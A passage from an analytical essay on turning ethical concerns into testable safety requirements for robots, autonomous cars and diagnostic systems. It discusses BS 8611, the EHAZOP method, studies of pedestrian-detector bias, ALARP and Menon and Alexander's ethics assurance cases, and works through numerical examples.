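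The narrow approach can still produce an acceptable robot if data protection law or hospital policy limits the recording before the safety engineer starts work. The engineer then designs the best log within that limit, perhaps one that keeps joint positions and motor forces but discards images after a minute. The BIG argument would put the woman's privacy and her physical safety in the same case, so a reader could see how much of each had been given up for the other. Neither approach determines how many minutes of video preventing a fall would justify. But under the narrow approach alone, a team that received no limit would have a documented reason only for recording more.

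The third case, a car that detects some pedestrians less reliably than others, looks like an ethical problem about discrimination. It is also plainly a safety problem, since a pedestrian whom the car fails to detect may die. Suppose that a detector misses 2% of adults and 4% of children in a test, and that children make up a tenth of the pedestrians. The overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 4\% = 2.2\%$$

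The car passes a requirement to miss no more than 2.5% of pedestrians, but fails a requirement to miss no more than 3% of any group, because it misses more than 3% of children. Both requirements are testable and concern physical injury, and an engineer with the narrowest scope could write either. Choosing between them means choosing whether to judge the total or protect each individual, which the railway example showed to be a moral choice.

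SCSC-153B would help the engineer find the problem, though perhaps not in every system. Its illustration includes a check for bias only at the stricter of the two levels. The less strict level requires standard measures of accuracy, which can give a single average for everyone. It is sensible to apply the stricter level to a system whose failures could kill people, and this would give the engineer separate figures for adults and children.

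Now suppose the developer improves the detector until it misses 1% of adults and 2% of children. Both rates are below the 3% limit, but children are still twice as likely to go undetected. The developer could equalize the rates by making the detector miss 2% of adults. That would injure more adults without protecting any children, and any safety engineer should refuse to do it. Equal treatment and low risk can therefore require different things, and defining "safety" to include fairness would not resolve the conflict.

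Spending more on detecting children is a better remedy, but someone has to decide when to stop. Under ALARP, the remaining gap is acceptable once the cost of closing it is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Koopman and Widen would allow a further limit on the gap itself, which could keep the car off the road even if it satisfied ALARP. Someone would still have to set that limit and explain to parents why it was not zero.

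## What types of safety requirement do ethical concerns introduce?

A limit on how often a car may fail to detect children turns an ethical concern into a requirement a tester can check. Other concerns need other kinds of requirement. A patient may object to being filmed even though the camera makes her safer, and a bereaved family may object that nobody can explain what a machine did. No standard sorts these requirements into types. The seven groups below gather concerns scattered through the safety and robotics literature, and another writer could reasonably divide them differently. X and Y mark values the engineer leaves blank.

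| Type | Sample requirement | Question for the decision-maker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing of risk | No listed group's injury rate shall exceed X times its rate under the service being replaced | How much extra risk may one group bear so that others bear less? | Injury rates for each group |
| Minimum performance | The car shall fail to detect no more than X% of any listed group of pedestrians | Which groups count, and what is the worst acceptable rate? | Tests on enough people from each group |
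| Information for consent | A week after setup, at least X% of users shall be able to state what the robot records and who can see it | What must people know before their agreement counts? | Interviews with users |
| Intervention and refusal | The robot shall stop within X seconds of a spoken or physical refusal | Who may stop it, and can anything override them? | Timed trials, including people with weak voices |
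| Records | The system shall keep the inputs to each safety-related action for X days | What should investigators be able to learn, and at what cost to privacy? | Reconstruction of staged accidents from the log |
| Indirect or delayed harm | After X months of use, doctors' unaided accuracy shall have fallen by no more than Y percentage points | Which remote effects must the operator prevent? | Tests before and after, with a comparison group |
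| Monitoring | The operator shall suspend a function within X hours of its breaking an agreed ethical limit more than Y times | How much departure is tolerable? | Deliberate faults, to see whether the monitor catches them |

Some of the blanks must be filled with something other than a number. For example, a requirement that covers "any listed group" is incomplete until someone writes the list, and whoever writes it decides which people get separate protection.

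### Finding the hazards

Someone has to notice the harm before engineers can write any of these requirements. An *ethical hazard* is a possible source of ethical harm, such as deception or loss of privacy, whether or not anyone is physically hurt. The British standards body BSI published a guide to such hazards in robots, BS 8611, in 2016 and revised it in 2023. BSI (2023) describes ethical hazards as broader than physical ones because they also include psychological and social hazards. The new edition updates its first table and two clauses to make ethical risks easier to identify.

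A trade-press article, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), describes the original edition of the guide. The developer considers which people and animals the robot is likely to affect, then consults a four-page table that lists each hazard with a risk, a way to reduce it and a way to check the result. The developer then assesses the risks, with or without numbers, and reduces them until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer does this by changing the design, or by adding safeguards where a design change is impracticable. The guide suggests six kinds of check: trials with users, software verification, expert guidance, economic and social assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests.

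The 2016 edition also offers the general benchmark that a robot should pose no more ethical risk than a human doing the same task. This is easier to apply to betraying a confidence, which a human carer can also do, than to filming a bedroom all night, which a human carer doesn't do. Developers cannot claim to comply with BS 8611, because it contains only guidance and recommendations. BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the project page for the revision, warns that the proposed remedies may not be enough in every situation.

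A list of hazards helps developers whose systems resemble the robots it was written for. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, complain that BS 8611 gives little guidance on applying its hazards to other systems. They add that engineers have no proven method for finding ethical hazards and no legal duty to show that they have dealt with them.

EHAZOP is an attempt at such a method. It adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team uses a fixed list of guide words to ask how each part of a system could go wrong. *EHAZOP* (2024), by Catherine Menon, Austen Rainer and three colleagues, introduced the method. The version in *X-HAZOP* (2025), by Menon, Rainer and colleagues, has eight guide words: *more*, *less*, *early*, *late*, *opposite*, *different*, *in addition* and *never*. Each describes a way the robot might differ from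 what its user expects.

The team starts with a plain description of the robot, then applies a guide word to one of the robot's functions, its physical design or its degree of autonomy, and asks "what if?" One function in the study was to offer to set up a video call with a relative when the robot detected that its user was lonely. Applying *more* to this function, the team asks what would happen if the robot made the offer more often than the user expected. A man who had felt content might start to wonder whether he was lonely. The team discusses whether this would be an ethical harm and, if so, records it.

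The first workshop used Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen, at the University of Hertfordshire. Besides the video calls, the participants considered a reminder to take medication and a prompt to stretch after a period without movement. The hazards they recorded included deception, loss of privacy and addiction to the robot, along with two that were missing from BS 8611. One was that the man could gradually lose confidence in his own feelings. The other was that he could come to see company as a cure for feeling bad instead of a pleasure, because the robot presents it that way.

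The five participants were university researchers who had already shown an interest in such workshops, so their success is weak evidence that the method would work for anyone else. A second workshop, with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 and a smaller robot called Pepper, is more informative. Menon and colleagues report that the pupils noticed more quickly than the researchers that some cultures value stillness and silence, which the robot would treat as problems to fix. The 2025 paper adds a third hazard missing from BS 8611, "cultural flattening", in which users lose touch with their own culture because the robot's prompts reflect another.

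Of the participants who answered the question after the second workshop, 75% thought they would have missed at least one hazard without EHAZOP. No comparison group discussed the same robot without guide words, so this remains their impression. The groups had time to try only some of the guide words, and neither workshop recruited the frail older people who are likely to use such robots. The method takes few resources and seems to work as a way to start a discussion, but developers can't assume the resulting list of hazards is complete.

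### Sharing risk between groups

Menon and Alexander illustrate risk transfer with a car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting one. They compare this with compulsory vaccination, which saves many lives but harms a few vulnerable people.

If X is 1 in the sample requirement, no listed group may become worse off. Menon has proposed a looser rule. A developer could justify a higher risk to pedestrians if the risk to drivers fell by at least as much, provided that the safety case includes the trade and all stakeholders know about it. Menon is more doubtful about trades over time. Autonomous cars might cause extra deaths while the technology is new and prevent many more later, but it isn't clear what could justify that trade.

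The sample requirement also needs an existing service as its baseline. Menon and Alexander point out that a diagnostic system in a remote region may not replace any doctor, so there is no earlier injury rate to multiply by X. The developer must instead compare the harm from wrong diagnoses with the harm from having no diagnosis.

A numerical example shows why a diagnostic system's alarm threshold matters. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill.

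| Threshold | Ill patients missed (false negatives) | Healthy patients flagged (false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 990 |
| High | 15 | 297 |

The low threshold finds ten more ill patients but sends 693 more healthy people for further tests, some of which could injure them. If $h_n$ is the average harm from a missed illness and $h_p$ the average harm from a false alarm, the low threshold causes less total harm when

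$$10\,h_n > 693\,h_p, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{h_n}{h_p} > 69.3$$

Engineers can measure how many sick patients a diagnostic system misses and how many healthy ones it flags, but they can't measure how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer found. They can write a requirement that the system shall miss no more than X% of patients who have the disease and flag no more than Y% of those who do not. To set X and Y, they can ask the hospital how many healthy people it would send for a biopsy to find one more cancer. To verify the requirement, they would run the system on patients whose true condition doctors had established by other means. They would report the two rates separately because, if 1% of patients had the disease, a system that called everyone healthy would be right 99% of the time.

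For driverless taxis, evidence about shared risk comes from injury rates for each kind of road user. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's taxis in four American cities with benchmarks for human drivers. Per mile, the taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

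These figures are good evidence against the crudest kind of risk transfer, in which passengers become safer at the expense of people outside the car. The distribution of the remaining risk can still change. If human drivers had injured 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, the same reductions would leave 8 injured pedestrians and 18 injured cyclists, and the cyclists' share of these injuries would rise from 50% to 69%. Menon and Alexander are concerned about relative increases like this as well as absolute ones, though I expect few cyclists would prefer human drivers, since injuries to cyclists would fall by 82%.

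The comparison cannot reveal a transfer within a category. Children and adults both count as pedestrians, so the pedestrian total could fall sharply even if children gained much less than adults or nothing at all. The comparison also would not count a patient who died because a stopped taxi delayed an ambulance. The benchmark includes drunk or speeding drivers, so Lundgren would consider it too easy to meet.

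### A minimum for each group

Researchers have tested whether detection software misses some groups of pedestrians more often than others. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that leading algorithms performed clearly worse on children. A larger study by Li, Sarro and colleagues, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), first reported that the miss rate was 19.67 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and 7.52 points higher for dark-skinned people than for light-skinned people. In the final version, renamed *Bias behind the Wheel* (2025), the gap for children is 20.14 points, but the gap for skin tone has almost vanished. On average, the detectors missed 29.71% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 30.15% of light-skinned ones.

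Li and colleagues ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two people independently labelled the clearly visible pedestrians as adults or children, and a third settled disagreements. A detector succeeded if the box it drew around a person overlapped the correct box by more than half. These are the results for four of the detectors and the average for all eight:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
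|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.82 |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.83 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.68 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.56 |
| Average of all eight | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.14 |

CSP has the smallest gap of the eight detectors, but it misses almost twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. A requirement that limited only the gap would favour CSP, although it is worse for both children and adults. A limit on the overall miss rate would not protect children either. Only 591 of the 20,115 people labelled by age were children, so Faster R-CNN misses less than 6% of the whole sample while missing more than a quarter of the children. A limit on each group's miss rate avoids both problems, so it makes sense to write that limit first and add one on the gap only if someone can justify it.

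The requirement should also specify conditions such as lighting. At night, the detectors missed an average of 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults. Li and colleagues think that children's small size in the images may explain much of this difference. If so, a developer might help children by improving the detection of small objects, and the software would not need to recognise anyone's age.

Detection of a rare group is difficult to test because there are few examples. One of the four collections, of European cities at night, contains 68 labelled children. Even if a detector found all 68, the 3/*n* rule that Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures rely on would show only that it missed fewer than about 4.4% of such children, so the collection is too small to verify a 3% limit.

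Anti-discrimination law would not recognise every group that needs a minimum. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians, using software to label each person's pose. The detectors were worse at finding people whose legs were together, whose elbows were straight or whom the camera saw from the side. Testing only for age, sex and skin tone would miss the side-view weakness, which matters most for safety because someone crossing in front of a car usually appears side-on.

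One detector, Cascade R-CNN, had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest bias across all the poses, so the developer would not have to trade accuracy for fairness. But Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not retest age, and Li and colleagues found that a version of the same detector missed 26.57% of children and 5.12% of adults.

The confidence threshold also made a large difference. Cascade R-CNN missed 1.20% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted every detection, however uncertain, and 10.80% when they counted only those with at least 75% confidence. As with the diagnostic alarm, a lower threshold has a drawback, because a car that reacts to every uncertain detection will sometimes brake hard when no one is there and may be hit from behind.

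Both studies used research detectors and still images. A car approaching a child takes many images and may also have radar or lidar, so these miss rates are not collision rates. A developer can find out whether the extra sensors close the gap by testing the complete car on each group.

### Consent and refusal

Menon considers the unlikely case of a passenger who understands every decision that an autonomous car's software might make. This passenger could consent to the risks of the journey, but the pedestrians along the route would not have consented, and giving the passenger more information cannot change that. Publishing how the car treats pedestrians would at least let them object, and Menon and Alexander suggest that certification in fields such as road transport should include an explanation of the system's ethical behaviour. Somebody would still have to decide whether a public body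 may accept the risk on the pedestrians' behalf.

A care robot's user can be asked directly for permission to monitor them, though asking once may not be enough. Participants in the EHAZOP workshops noted that someone could agree to monitoring and later forget about it. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* adds that some users cannot read a manual, notice a warning light or understand an alarm. An engineer might therefore require the robot to explain its monitoring aloud every X weeks and ask again for permission. To check whether this worked, interviewers could ask users what the robot records and who sees it, and count the correct answers. A signed form would be poor evidence. The decision-maker must decide which facts people need to know, and who may agree for a person with dementia.

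People also need a way to say no. Suppose the robot reminds a woman to take her tablets and she refuses. The robot could drop the subject, ask again later or tell her nurse. An engineer can require that the robot not repeat a declined suggestion more than X times a day, and can test this by refusing repeatedly. The right value of X depends on how much danger justifies pestering a competent adult, and it is probably higher for heart medicine than for stretching exercises. The EHAZOP participants found that repeated interruptions could also do harm by making it hard to concentrate.

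Giving people the power to intervene also creates a hazard. The table in BS 8611:2016 includes a robot's misplaced trust in a human, which could leave it under malign or inadequate control. If a care robot obeyed everyone in the house, an abusive relative could cancel a call for help. The decision-maker therefore has to decide who may stop each function, as well as how quickly it must stop. Tests should include an unauthorised person trying to take control.

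### Records that explain an accident

In the earlier example of a care robot that drops its user, keeping records can conflict with privacy. Even with plenty of video, investigators may still not know why the robot moved. BS 8611:2016 advises developers to consider why an autonomous system makes a decision as well as what it does.

Learning complicates this because two robots that leave the factory identical may learn different habits in different homes, and so pose different risks. The guide says that designers and operators should be able to identify such changes in each robot. A requirement for records should therefore cover the robot's sensor readings, its software version and what it had learned by the time of the accident. To verify the requirement, engineers could stage a fall with a dummy and check whether investigators who did not see it can work out the cause from the log. The people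 who decide how long to keep the log should know the result, because a log that doesn't help explain accidents would do little to justify the loss of privacy.

### Indirect and delayed harm

Some harm arises even though no machine malfunctions. Menon describes autonomous cars that all choose the same fast route and jam it, because no car would gain by choosing another. Traffic may also depend on unwritten courtesies, such as letting a driver out of a side street. In medicine, Menon and Alexander warn that systems that each optimise their own part of a patient's care could send people for unnecessary scans. Doctors who rely on a diagnostic system may also gradually lose the ability to diagnose without it.

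Engineers can test for the loss of skill by giving doctors unfamiliar cases before the hospital introduces the system and comparable cases some months later, without the system both times. They could also test doctors who never used the system, to check whether accuracy had fallen for some other reason. The hospital must decide how large a fall it can accept. That depends partly on how often the system is likely to be unavailable, which the engineers can estimate.

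Traffic jams are harder to attribute to one company, because each can blame the others' cars. A requirement might limit how many of one fleet's cars use a residential street in an hour, with simulation and traffic counts as evidence of compliance. But ten companies could each comply and still fill the street, so the city would need to set the limit for all the fleets together.

Menon and Alexander's military example probably cannot become a safety requirement. Public reluctance to lose soldiers discourages governments from going to war, and armed robots could weaken that restraint. This might make wars more frequent, or make governments more willing to intervene for humanitarian reasons. No trial of a sentry gun could measure either effect, and writing a requirement with a value left blank would only make the matter look more technical than it is. A government should consider these effects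 before ordering the weapon.

### Monitoring for departures

A developer can adopt an ethical position and still build a system that departs from it. Menon and Alexander call such departures "ethically hazardous" behaviours. They want developers to compare what the system does with what the position requires, then reduce any conflicts as far as reasonably practicable, much as ALARP requires for physical risk. They expect this comparison to be incomplete, because developers are unlikely to fully define either the system's behaviour or its ethics. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep checking for conflicts after release.

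Suppose a city requires autonomous cars to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist. A monitor could measure the distance each time and alert the operator if more than X in 1,000 overtakes were too close. Engineers could verify the monitor by making a test car pass dummy cyclists at 1.2 metres and timing the alert. They should measure the distance with separate equipment, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist will not record passing too close. The number of overtakes also matters, because by the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 without a breach are enough to support a claim of fewer than about one breach in 1,000, but 300 are not.

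BS 8611:2016 discusses a similar device, an "ethical verification system" that operates independently of the robot's main controls. A robot might have several, such as one to detect breaches of privacy and another to detect environmental harm, and these could conflict. If a care robot's privacy monitor switched off the camera whenever the user undressed, a monitor that checked for falls might switch it back on. The engineer can specify which monitor takes priority and test that it does, but someone else has to decide which one should. Machines from different makers can also conflict, and Menon and Alexander warn that systems with different ethical positions may be unable to operate together in an ethically compatible way.

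## How can a safety case record an ethical choice that its authors did not make?

A monitor can detect that a car has departed from an ethical position only if someone has written the position down, and an ordinary safety case has no obvious place for it. A safety case can show that a car's total risk is acceptable without showing that pedestrians now bear more of that risk, or who decided that they should. Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2019) presents the final version of a method for recording this information. The developer builds an *ethics assurance case* alongside the safety case. Its top claim is that the system's behaviour is ethically acceptable in its context, and it includes the ethical decision as a premise. Engineers turn the decision into a priority among risks, derive requirements from that priority, and show that the system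 meets them.

### Why several designs can pass the same test

The method starts from a gap in ALARP. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) examined real safety arguments from several industries and found that engineers commonly showed that the risk from each hazard was ALARP, then concluded that the risk of the whole system was too. That doesn't follow, because hazards interact. On a submarine, a measure that reduces the risk of fire may increase the risk of drowning. Hazards can also compete for the same protection. A nurse who can catch a fault in one infusion pump may miss simultaneous faults in four, even though the analysis of each pump assumes she will be paying attention to it.

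Costs cause a similar problem. Suppose a £6 million sensor would prevent two deaths, one from each of two hazards. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and the developer must be willing to pay up to twice that, each hazard justifies spending only £4 million. A developer who assesses the hazards separately could therefore reject the sensor both times. Assessed together, the hazards justify spending £8 million, so the developer has to fit the sensor.

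Engineers therefore have to compare whole designs. Let $R$ be a design's total risk and $C$ its cost. In a slightly rearranged form, the condition that Menon and colleagues give is that a design is ALARP unless some alternative has a lower total risk $R'$ and either costs no more, or has a higher cost $C'$ but satisfies

$$\frac{R-R'}{C'-C} > f$$

where $f$ is the smallest reduction in risk per pound that the developer has to pay for. If preventing a death is worth £2 million and the developer must pay up to ten times that, $f$ is one death per £20 million.

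This condition concerns only total risk. If two designs have the same total risk and nobody can reduce it at a proportionate cost, both are ALARP, however differently they distribute the risk. A company may choose the cheaper one, and project managers have long known how to justify that choice. Menon and Alexander observe that developers have had no comparable way to record an ethical reason for preferring one design to another. A company might not know that it had a choice, because the law doesn't require it to look for alternatives of equal risk.

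Sometimes a contract determines how risk is divided, without anyone deciding that the balance is right. Menon and colleagues describe a military system in which one team is responsible for training and another for operations. Practising in every condition that a crew might meet makes training more dangerous but operations safer. If the teams share information, they can agree to accept more risk in training. But if each must show that its own part is ALARP, the training team has a reason to practise only in daylight, and the crew may attempt its first night manoeuvre on a real mission.

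### Three designs with the same total

Suppose a city plans to replace human-driven taxis with autonomous ones and can choose from three designs. The invented figures below give the number of people injured per unit of distance driven.

| | Occupants | Other drivers | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 50 | 40 | 150 |
| Design A | 40 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Design B | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
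| Design C | 15 | 30 | 45 | 90 |

If nobody can improve any of the designs at a proportionate cost and no individual's risk is intolerable, all three are ALARP. Each also prevents 60 injuries, so the city can't use the total to choose among them.

Menon and colleagues describe two approaches to reducing risk fairly. *Fairness in improvement* means reducing every risk by a similar amount. Design A fits this approach because each group has 20 fewer injuries. *Fairness in outcome* means bringing every risk to a similar level, starting with the highest. Design B fits this one. They suggest fairness in improvement where there is a good reason for one group to face more risk than another, as with workers at a nuclear plant and the public outside it. Fairness in outcome may be better where one group bears a disproportionate share of the risk without justification.

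Design C is the best for taxi passengers, but it raises injuries among pedestrians and cyclists from 40 to 45. Because it prevents 65 injuries elsewhere, it still passes Menon's test that one group's risk may rise if another's falls by at least as much. Menon and Alexander (2017) keep that test in *A Safety-Case Approach to Ethical Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, the first paper on the method. The sample requirement on sharing risk forbids any group's injury rate from exceeding X times its rate under the old service. Someone still has to choose X, and a value of 1 excludes design C while a value of 1.125 admits it.

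The names of the two approaches are less precise than they seem. An engineer told to implement "fairness in improvement" could defend either of two designs, because Menon and Alexander's 2018 paper defines the term as equal absolute reductions but also recommends it for a machine that should leave the relative distribution of risk as human drivers left it. Keeping the human proportions while reducing the total to 90 would give 36 injuries to occupants, 30 to other drivers, and 24 to pedestrians and cyclists. Design A, which makes equal absolute reductions, changes those proportions. The occupants' share of all injuries rises from 40% to 44%, and the share among pedestrians and cyclists falls from 27% to 22%.

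Fairness in outcome has a similar problem, because B equalises the number of injuries in each group, not the risk to each person. Suppose that for every taxi passenger there are two other drivers and three pedestrians or cyclists on the same streets. Design C's 15, 30 and 45 injuries would then give everyone the same individual risk, so C would be the design that satisfied fairness in outcome, even though it looks worst for pedestrians. The table also counts a broken wrist and a broken spine as one injury each, so a city that cared about severity would need other figures.

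A city that wants the safety requirements to reflect its decision should therefore choose the numbers as well as the ethical principle. "Reduce injuries in each group by 20 per unit of distance" is harder to misread than "be fair".

### Describing a risk by more than its size

Two risks can be equal in size and still differ in ways that matter to the person choosing between them. Menon and Alexander ask developers to record three further facts about each risk:

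- The exposed population might be the car's passengers, other road users, pedestrians and cyclists, or people who live near the road.
- The "effective risk horizon" is where and when the harm happens. A collision hurts people nearby at once, a traffic jam may delay an ambulance several streets away, and a carcinogenic fuel may cause cancer years later.
- The cause might be a security flaw, for example, or a fault in a particular component.

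These facts let the developer explain why it treated two risks of the same size differently, but they don't rank the risks. A distant harm is not automatically better or worse than a near one, and a pedestrian may judge the two differently than the developer does.

In an earlier manuscript of the article, Menon and Alexander called the second factor the "area of impact" and used the factors to build ten risk profiles. Eight of the profiles come from the characteristics of a risk, including its likelihood and severity, and the other two are the fairness approaches.

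| Risk profile | What the developer reduces first | A design choice from the manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The commonest harms | Steadier driving, which may occasionally mean failing to identify an object |
| Severity | Rare catastrophes, such as crashes involving many cars | More sensitive detection, which makes driving less efficient |
| Exposure | Harm to a named group | Giving children priority over adults when a collision is unavoidable |
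| Local | Harm close to the car | Routes that suit the area where the cars operate, whatever happens outside it |
| Global | Harm elsewhere in the road network | Routes that limit disruption outside that area |
| Time-critical | Immediate harm | A choice between two fuels |
| Long-term benefit | Total harm over the long term | Releasing cars before enough evidence exists that they are as safe as human drivers |
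| Risk causes | Harm from a particular source | A component with better security updates but less accurate diagnostics |
| Fairness in improvement | Every risk, by a similar amount | Similar gains for cyclists, pedestrians and everyone else |
| Fairness in outcome | The highest risks, until all are similar | Giving priority to detecting and avoiding vulnerable road users |

Several of these profiles need another decision before an engineer can use them. In the taxi example, an exposure profile favors design A if the city names pedestrians and cyclists, and design C if it names occupants. If the city names other drivers, the profile doesn't favor any design, because they suffer 30 injuries under each one. The likelihood and severity profiles can't distinguish between the designs either without data on how bad the injuries are.

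Two of the manuscript's own examples also show how easily a profile can fail to match its purpose. In the fuel example, developers who care about the environment choose a fuel that may irritate people's lungs now over one that may damage the environment. The manuscript presents this as the time-critical profile, but that profile gives priority to reducing immediate harm, so it would favour the other fuel. The manuscript also presents fairness in outcome as the choice for developers who particularly want to protect pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. This works only if those people start with the highest risk. In the taxi example, pedestrians and cyclists start with the fewest injuries, so B helps them least, preventing 10 injuries among them compared with 30 among occupants.

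The manuscript warns that choosing and combining profiles is complex and leaves the matter to later validation. The 2019 article drops the list, and Menon and Alexander propose to draw up a new one with people from industry. The existing list is not yet ready for engineers to select from directly, so they should use the ten profiles as prompts for a conversation with the decision-maker, who might find it easier to recognise a priority in the list than to invent one.

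### The argument and its evidence

For the structure of the ethics assurance case, Menon and Alexander adapt four principles from a British defence standard on safety:

- P1: developers define the ethics requirements, without contradictions and in enough detail to act on.
- P2: the intent of those requirements survives as developers break them down into smaller ones.
- P3: developers show that the system and their own conduct satisfy the requirements.
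- P4: the system remains safe, and developers find and deal with any new behaviour that conflicts with the requirements.

Claims labelled A1 to E1 put these principles into practice. The last column below supposes that the city has chosen design A.

| Claim | What the developer must show | Typical evidence | In the taxi example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The team followed its professional code | Audits and development records | An auditor confirms that nobody discarded awkward crash simulations |
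| B1.1 | The ethics of the system's behaviour are specific enough | Laws, policies, consultation results and objections | The city's decision that every group must have 20 fewer injuries |
| B1.2 | Those ethics fit the law and social norms where the system will operate | A reasoned comparison with what the public expects | A review of how residents expect driverless taxis to behave near schools |
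| C1.1 | A risk profile states the trade-offs | The written profile | Target rates of 40, 30 and 20 |
| C1.2 | The design follows the profile | Design requirements and evidence from the safety case | Requirements on speed, clearance and detection, each linked to a target |
| D1 | The system behaves as the ethics require | Tests that reviewers can trace back to the requirements | Injury rates for each group in simulations and trials |
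| E1 | Developers reduce later conflicts as far as reasonably practicable | Analysis of new behaviour and new surroundings | A check on each group's rate after every software update |

The safety case and the ethics assurance case share much of their evidence. Claim C1.2 refers to the safety case for proof that the car meets its design requirements, so engineers don't have to repeat the tests. In the 2017 version, Menon and Alexander put the design, the risk decisions and any remaining gaps under a single claim. The later version divides that claim, which helps a reviewer see whether the engineers misunderstood the decision, built the wrong thing or failed to notice a change after release.

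In claim B1, the case can record a choice that its authors did not make. A cyclist who thinks the city should have chosen a different design can dispute B1 without knowing anything about sensors, and an engineer who thinks the taxis will injure 30 pedestrians and cyclists instead of 20 can dispute D1 without having a view on fairness. Including the city's decision in the argument shows readers that the engineers relied on it, but doesn't make the decision correct.

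However, the template does not require the decision to come from outside the development team. In Menon and Alexander's process, the developers identify the ethics that will govern the car and negotiate the risk profile. They could support B1.1 with academic papers and earlier designs without asking anyone who lives in the city. To record somebody else's choice, the entry under B1.1 would also have to state who made it, what authority they had, and what alternatives they saw. The alternatives matter because a city that approved design A without seeing any others did not choose how to share the risk.

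B1.2 offers some protection against a poor decision. It requires the car to behave as people could reasonably expect an autonomous car to behave in that place, which need not be how a human would drive. Expectations on a motorway differ from those outside a school. If residents would expect a taxi to pose no more danger to them than the one it replaced, it would be hard to show that design C satisfies this claim, whatever X the developer preferred.

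Developers fill in the template over seven phases. They examine their own professional conduct, find out what norms apply, gather the ethics requirements, build the system, test it, monitor it in use, and eventually withdraw it. Serious doubts about the team's conduct can stop the project in the first phase. If the chosen ethics don't fit the norms, or the system fails its ethics tests, the team returns to the requirements. If the released system starts to break the requirements, the team goes back further, to the norms, because people may be using it in a setting that nobody considered.

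A project could follow all seven phases and still lack enough evidence for D1. Suppose the taxis drive one unit of distance and injure 20 pedestrians and cyclists. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12 to 31, which includes both design A's figure of 20 and design B's 30. Someone therefore has to tell the developer how confident the city wants to be. The defence standard has a further principle about confidence in the evidence, but Menon and Alexander found no immediate counterpart for ethics and left the subject for later work.

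### From "avoid harming children" to a test

In the manuscript's one short example of the translation, Menon and Alexander turn the principle "avoid harming children" into a design decision to choose components that are better at detecting children and telling them apart from adults. A tester can't check "better", so the engineers have to define it more precisely.

They could start with the distance a car needs to stop. At 9 metres per second, or about 20 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared travels

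$$9 \times 0.5 + \frac{9^2}{2 \times 6} = 11.25 \text{ metres}$$

before it stops. Allowing some margin, the engineers might require detection at 15 metres. The full chain would then look like this:

| Step | Entry | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical decision | Avoid harming children | B1.1 |
| Risk profile | Exposure, with children as the named group | C1.1 |
| Design decision | Use sensors and software that detect children well | C1.2 |
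| Requirement | At up to 9 metres per second, the car shall detect at least X% of children standing in its path 15 metres ahead, by day and by night | C1.2 |
| Test | Repeated approaches to child-sized dummies of several heights | D1 |
| Monitoring | A check on missed and late detections of children in service | E1 |

The decision-maker supplies X, and the engineers supply the 15 metres. At 13 metres per second, the same car would need about 20.6 metres to stop, so the engineers would have to require detection at a longer range or make the car drive more slowly where children are likely to be. Both options serve the principle, but the first may cost more and the second makes journeys longer, so the decision-maker may also want a say in choosing between them.

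More sensitive detection also causes more false alarms. The exposure profile requires the engineers to accept some of them to protect children, but it doesn't set a limit on the resulting rear-end collisions.

A requirement to "avoid harming children" leaves open whether a car should only brake for anyone in its path or also spare a child over an adult when it can't avoid hitting one of them. The car needs to tell children from adults only for the second purpose. The manuscript's component could serve either purpose, and its sample exposure profile includes the preference for hitting an adult. A city council that voted for the requirement may have wanted better sensors and never considered that preference.

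P2 is meant to prevent this kind of drift, but the engineers who check whether a requirement preserves the original intent may be the same people who misread that intent. A simple precaution is to take the finished requirements, including any rule about whom to hit, back to the council and ask whether they match what it meant. The council's written answer would be good evidence for claim C1.

### Whose reasons go on record

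In five of the manuscript's 13 sample situations, the developer prefers some risks to others because of its reputation, insurance or liability. One developer wants fewer accidents because accidents are bad publicity. Another wants to avoid being the first whose car injures a child. Menon and Alexander let the template include such motives so that the record would contain developers' actual reasons as well as the ones stakeholders would like to hear.

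They add that a selfish motive may make claim B1 hard to justify even when the behaviour is acceptable. If a company makes its cars drive steadily to protect its reputation, the cars may still drive well. Separating the reason from the behaviour lets a reviewer reject the reason but accept the behaviour.

This depends on companies being candid in a document that regulators, and perhaps an injured person's lawyers, will read. A company that preferred design C because its customers ride inside the taxis could instead write that it valued "the greatest improvement for those most at risk". Design C would fit that description, since occupants had the highest injury rate under human drivers, so the false motive would be hard to detect. The figures would be easier to check, and they would show that injuries among pedestrians and cyclists had risen from 40 to 45, whatever reason the company gave.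 A regulator should therefore insist on the figures for each group before it considers motives.

The method prescribes no ethical principles, but it sets one limit on what a developer may enter by assuming compliance with the UK Human Rights Act and equivalent laws elsewhere in Europe. It is therefore not neutral towards an ethical theory that would override the rights those laws protect.

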